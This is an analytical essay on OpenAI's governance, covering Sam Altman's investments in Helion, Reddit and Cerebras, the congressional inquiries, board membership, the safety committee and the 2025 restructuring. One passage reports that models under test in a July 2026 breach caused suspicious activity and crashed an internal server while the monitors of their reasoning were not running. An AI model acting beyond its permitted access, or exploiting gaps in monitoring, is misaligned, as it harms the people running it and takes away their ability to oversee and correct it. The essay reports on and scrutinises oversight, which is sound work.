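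GeekWire puts Altman's stake in Helion at roughly one-third, worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, which Reuters rounds to $1.7 billion. At Helion's valuation of $5.4 billion, the stake is closer to 31 per cent. The exact share matters because OpenAI must state on its tax return whether the charity did business with its officers, or with an entity they control through a stake of more than 35 per cent. OpenAI answered "no" for 2024, the year it signed its first agreement with Helion. This looks consistent with the form's rules because the stake is below the threshold and the question covers the nonprofit but not its subsidiaries, so a conflict of this size need not appear on the return.

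Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion, and Altman called their 2024 agreement "a way for us to have the opportunity to do that in the future". He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

Altman later went further and proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. At that price, his own stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Helion was then short of cash and behind on its technical commitments. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but staff who reviewed the proposal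 doubted that it was viable, and some were uneasy that he was pushing for it.

OpenAI declined to invest, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), another summary of the *Journal*'s reporting. It instead obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) reported that Helion raised the money in June 2026. That valuation is less than half the one in Altman's proposal. This suggests that the sceptical staff had good reason for their doubts, though a later price can't prove what Helion was worth earlier.

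The best evidence that OpenAI's controls work is that the chief executive asked for a deal that would have enriched him and was refused. OpenAI has not explained who refused it or why. The Audit Committee may have stopped the deal, or the staff may have thought it was a bad investment.

Molo asked Altman what his recusal meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", both of which come late in a deal.

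| Step | Altman's reported part | Did the recusal he described cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the deal | Asked the board to explore one in late 2022; later proposed the $500 million investment | No |
| Recommending it | Vouched for Helion to the board | No |
| Evaluation by staff | Remained chief executive while employees assessed his proposal | No |
| Negotiation | Said he was recused on both sides of the 2024 agreement | Unclear |
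| Decision to proceed | Stayed out | Yes |
| Final approval of terms | Stayed out, and did not sign the 2024 agreement | Yes |

Suggesting and recommending a deal is not in itself a breach. The tax authority's sample policy also lets an interested person make the case before leaving the room. This depends on the people who remain being free to say no, and directors can refuse more easily than employees whose boss made the proposal. The House committee's letter cites reports that some employees avoided a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. If the reports are right, the conflict also damaged the written record that a later reviewer would need.

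Formal recusal did not cover Altman's dealings outside OpenAI either. He asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally. OpenAI's directors had no vote on the Helion investment, but SoftBank had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy. Altman also told the court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power. He chaired Helion, which hoped to sell energy to OpenAI, until he left its board in March 2026.

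Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, defended Altman in court, calling him "transparent" and stressing that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* (2026). Given Taylor's testimony and Altman's own approach to the board in 2022, Helion is better described as a disclosed conflict that OpenAI managed only at the end of the process than as a hidden one.

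Stoke Space, a rocket maker backed by Altman's family office, may be a different case. GeekWire, citing the *Journal*, reports that Altman approached the company in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. Shopifreaks reports that some employees and board members were unaware of, or uncomfortable with, the Helion and Stoke proposals, but does not make clear whether any board members were among those unaware. If any were, the policy failed at its first step.

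### Reddit and Cerebras

The Reddit deal was an early test of the policy. Altman's holdings in Reddit were worth more than $600 million when the company listed its shares in March 2024, the same month OpenAI announced the stronger rules. In May, OpenAI signed a content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations.

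Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the matter best. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal." By his account, the board knew of his interest and set conditions, which puts the deal among the disclosed conflicts. But "recusal" is the wrong word, since someone who negotiates a price has not withdrawn from the decision. A board that sees only the final terms may also struggle to tell whether a different negotiator would have got better ones.

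Altman has far less money in Cerebras, but its contract with OpenAI is far larger. Reuters puts the computing deal at $10 billion. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review, puts it at $20 billion and dates the contract to about two months after OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Molo questioned Altman about the deal, but Reuters reports no specific answer. Altman had told the court generally that he recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested.

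Altman's $3.2 million stake is small next to the $4 billion fortune *Forbes* credits him with, so it gave him little reason to distort a contract of this size. The greater difficulty was finding people with no interest in the contract to review it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also held shares in Cerebras. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 counts eight of its nine directors as independent, so if Altman is the exception, D'Angelo is counted as independent. That test concerns a director's ties to OpenAI, and a director can meet it while owning part of a supplier. Taylor has a similar overlap, because he runs Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card* lists as an OpenAI partner. The review calls these dealings a "pattern of self-dealing", but the shareholdings alone do not show that anyone influenced a contract or that OpenAI overpaid.

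### The congressional and state inquiries

In a letter dated 8 May 2026, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Altman for a briefing from the officer who oversees the Audit Committee, every document since 2015 about that committee, and all current and past conflict policies for directors and officers. He set a deadline of 22 May. The letter was part of an investigation into whether companies use charitable capital to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold stakes. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan had asked about OpenAI's conflict rules in August 2024, but Comer's request was broad enough to include the policy's unpublished text.

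The letter makes allegations based on press reports and contains no findings. Its theory also fits the Helion investment poorly, because OpenAI rejected the proposal and no charitable money went into Helion through it. The committee would have a stronger case for examining the power agreements. Shopifreaks reports that Helion used its deal with OpenAI to attract other investors, so the deal may have raised the value of Altman's stake even though OpenAI had bought no electricity.

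On 12 May ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected share offering. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny". According to The Decoder, they were concerned that a newly listed OpenAI would quickly join the major stock indexes, so pension funds and small investors would automatically own its shares and bear the cost of any self-dealing. The Decoder counts six attorneys general, but Reuters names ten. The Decoder also says the House committee demanded testimony, but in his letter Comer asked for a briefing and documents.

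Wieder (2026) reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI's representatives did not immediately respond to questions about the House letter. The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's request. Months later, *OpenAI Report Card* cited both inquiries and reported no result from either. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter, since the jury found only that he had sued too late.

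The share offering may reveal more than either inquiry. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft offering document with the SEC in June 2026 and said it had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Chang expected the process to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments (2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*). Under SEC rules, a company going public must disclose significant transactions in which its directors and officers have a material interest, and describe how it reviews and approves them. OpenAI might not have to publish the whole policy, but it would have to disclose who decides on a deal when Altman has a financial interest in the other party.

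## Can the reformed board hold the chief executive to account?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, think a company like OpenAI cannot be relied on to supervise itself. The board that replaced them is larger and better organised, and its safety committee has formally asked for models to be delayed. But it has never had to show that it could remove Altman and keep him from returning, which the previous board failed to do.

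### The former directors' case

Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement on 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings. They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They also said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission.

Toner and McCauley (2024) made a fuller argument in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in *The Economist* on 26 May. They had joined the board in 2021 and 2018 respectively, hoping its structure could be a blueprint for others. They concluded from experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and called on governments to regulate. They also objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had not released the full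 findings. According to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, they stood by Altman's dismissal and saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview that month. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Her more serious charge, quoted by Slashdot, was that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked.

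Both women testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. McCauley said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the business. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports related testimony from two former executives. Mira Murati, once the chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever said he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal.

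### The board's reply

Taylor and Summers answered in *The Economist* on 30 May 2024. They did not accept the two women's account of events, and said that both had given "ample input" to the review. They argued that, according to its findings, no AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They also said they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. Taylor said separately that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter. Two years later, testifying about Altman's outside investments, Taylor called him "transparent".

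Much of this does not address the former directors' complaint, which was that they could not trust what Altman told them. That complaint could be true even if WilmerHale was right that worries about product safety had not motivated the dismissal. Altman's openness with Taylor and Summers is also weak evidence of how open he was with the board in 2022 and 2023, since he had just got his job back and knew that the new directors were examining his record.

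The former directors have not proved their case either. The published findings neither confirm nor reject the charge that Altman misled them, and the jury never decided it. Murati's evidence supports theirs, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because the directors relied partly on what executives had told them. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of misunderstandings.

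The ChatGPT launch is the weakest of Toner's examples. Taylor and Summers pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This explains how managers could have thought the launch too minor to mention, though it doesn't contradict her claim that the board learned of it from Twitter. Inaccurate reports about safety processes would be much harder to excuse, and their general statement that Altman was forthcoming in 2024 does not address them.

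Toner and McCauley are right about the facts of disclosure, since OpenAI released only a summary of the review. Their "ample input" to the review shows that the lawyers heard them, but it doesn't help an employee or a regulator who wants to know what the lawyers concluded about Altman's honesty.

Kachwala reports that the board agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs regulation. The two sides still disagree about how far OpenAI's directors can restrain the company in the meantime, which depends on who the directors are and what powers they have.

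### Who sits on the board

Seven people, including Altman, made up the board after the announcement of March 2024. These are the main changes since:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joins |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter, the AI safety researcher, joins |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joins |
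| May 2025 | OpenAI names Fidji Simo to run its applications business; she later leaves the board |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein |
| By July 2026 | David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who both run banks, join |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, joins the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Simo, one of the three directors who joined in March 2024, later went to work for Altman, whom she had supervised as a director. OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed the other two, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, as independent directors in June 2026. Taylor is the only member of the Special Committee still on the board.

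The first two appointments filled gaps in expertise. OpenAI chose Nakasone for his knowledge of cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2024) and stressed Kolter's technical work on safety when it announced his appointment (OpenAI, 2024). The next three directors all came from finance. The OpenAI Foundation credited Vélez and Vince with experience of leading global institutions through technological change. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that both men run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, which could create conflicts of interest.

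### The guidelines and the mission committee

Outsiders know less about the corporate governance guidelines than about any other promise OpenAI made in March 2024. OpenAI said it was adopting them but did not include the text. The guidelines were voluntary until October 2025, when the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure required it to have robust guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and what standard it applies. Companies commonly put that standard in their governance guidelines, so the request suggests that OpenAI had either not published its guidelines or not defined the standard in them.

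The Mission & Strategy committee is almost as obscure. OpenAI created it to advance the core mission, the central task of a charity that controls a business. But when OpenAI announced the appointments of Nakasone and Kolter, it assigned both to the safety and security committee, which is the only committee it mentions in its 2026 description of the board. The restructuring agreements require three committees on OpenAI Group's board, for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, but none for the mission. Outsiders therefore have no decision or recommendation to judge the mission committee by, and can't tell whether it still meets.

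### The Safety and Security Committee

The safety committee has become the most visible check on management, although OpenAI did not promise one in March 2024. The board formed it on 28 May, two days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared and the same month that Sutskever and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left the company. Leike had accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

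At first the committee was poorly placed to restrain the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, along with five of its own technical and policy experts, so six of the nine members were Altman or people who worked under him. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted at once that Altman's role could attract scrutiny.

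As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, that the committee would become an independent body of the board. Kolter would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and OpenAI staff would no longer sit on it. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

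Kolter testified at the Musk trial about how the committee had used this power. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, in testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that management had not resisted. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's directors can overrule its commercial timetable, though he did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has not yet asked for anything very costly.

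The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 exposed a limit of the committee's best-known power, which applies when OpenAI is about to release a model. The models involved in the breach were still in testing. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that its tools for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

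OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards. It has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee had much the same difficulty Toner described, because part-time directors can act only on what the company tells them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. The restructuring agreements require the business to provide the resources and staff the Foundation reasonably needs.

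### How the 2025 restructuring changed the directors' duties

Before October 2025 the business was a limited liability company under the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties to the charity. On 28 October OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must pursue its stated mission but also weigh the interests of stockholders and others. The nonprofit kept a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. It appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

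The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after securing 20 concessions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with California and a statement issued by Delaware. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. The Safety and Security Committee remained part of the Foundation, with authority to require safeguards or halt a release.

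So the directors must now ignore profit in safety decisions but may consider it in others, and some decisions are hard to classify. Suppose the board learned that a chief executive had given it a false account of a failed safety test. Whether to release the model would clearly be a safety decision. Whether to keep the chief executive is less clear. If that is an ordinary management decision, the directors may weigh how his departure would affect the share price. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain has asked it to release the contract language and the board resolution that define the committee's authority.

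### The overlap between the two boards

Largely the same people run the Foundation and the company it is supposed to control. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Critics say these directors have divided loyalties, and that the Foundation's power to replace the Group's directors is worth little if the Foundation's directors would have to replace themselves.

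OpenAI says the arrangement is meant to advance the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's board meetings learn more about the business than outsiders would, and it might be easier to withhold information from a separate charity board. The agreements also require the shared directors to train each year on their duties to each board. But training does not settle what a director should do when the two duties conflict, and OpenAI has published no example of such a conflict or how the directors resolved it.

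The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, with the deadline weeks away, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named one. Christiano's appointment that month appears to meet the requirement. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked for the US government on testing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the Group's. OpenAI had said that a Foundation director would "transition" to the Foundation-only role. It appointed someone new instead, so no existing director had to give up a vote at the Group.

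In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour outsiders can verify. By November he was saying of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Having a member who will say this in public makes the board less likely to approve whatever the chief executive proposes, but he has only one vote, and only at the Foundation.

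If nobody has left since June 2026 except as announced, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also vote on the Group's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are the specialists in AI safety. In a Delaware corporation the board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so five of the nine shared directors could remove Altman directly, and Kolter and Christiano could not vote on it. The Foundation could also replace the Group's directors with people willing to dismiss him. If a simple majority is enough, this would take six of the Foundation's eleven votes, so the two specialists would need four shared directors to join them, one fewer than direct removal requires.

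### Legal power and practical power

In 2023 the directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent, and WilmerHale later concluded that they had acted within their discretion. Even so, they agreed to reinstate him four days later.

The pressure came from people who had no vote. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2023) described how Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered Altman a job while also supporting his return to OpenAI. Altman could therefore continue his work elsewhere if the board held out. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, attacked the directors in an opinion piece, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, citing them as an example of how "the wrong boards can damage companies". McCauley testified that the directors also heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees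 to say there had been "an evil coup".

The directors' only answer to all this was to let the company collapse, which they had told employees could be consistent with the mission. In the end they were unwilling to do it. The AI critic Gary Marcus takes this as proof of their good faith (Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*), since they saw no safety emergency that would justify destroying OpenAI. He is probably right about their motives. But their unwillingness also meant that employees could reverse the decision to fire Altman by threatening to leave together. Altman came out of the negotiations with what Fortune (2023) called "a more favorable board", so he had some influence over who would supervise him.

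The prior board could have avoided some of that weakness. It acted in haste and gave no examples in its public statement. It would have had a better chance of success with evidence it could show to staff, a successor ready and Microsoft informed in advance. The present directors have much more experience of running large organisations and would be less likely to repeat those mistakes.

Dismissing Altman would now put more money at risk, however. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU, about ten times as much as in late 2023. Employees with shares have far more to lose from a crisis, and so does the Foundation, whose stake Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. The Foundation intends to spend that money on its mission. If Altman's removal cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper. Its directors could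 reasonably see that as harm to the mission, but the same stake also gives them a financial reason to keep a chief executive they no longer trust.
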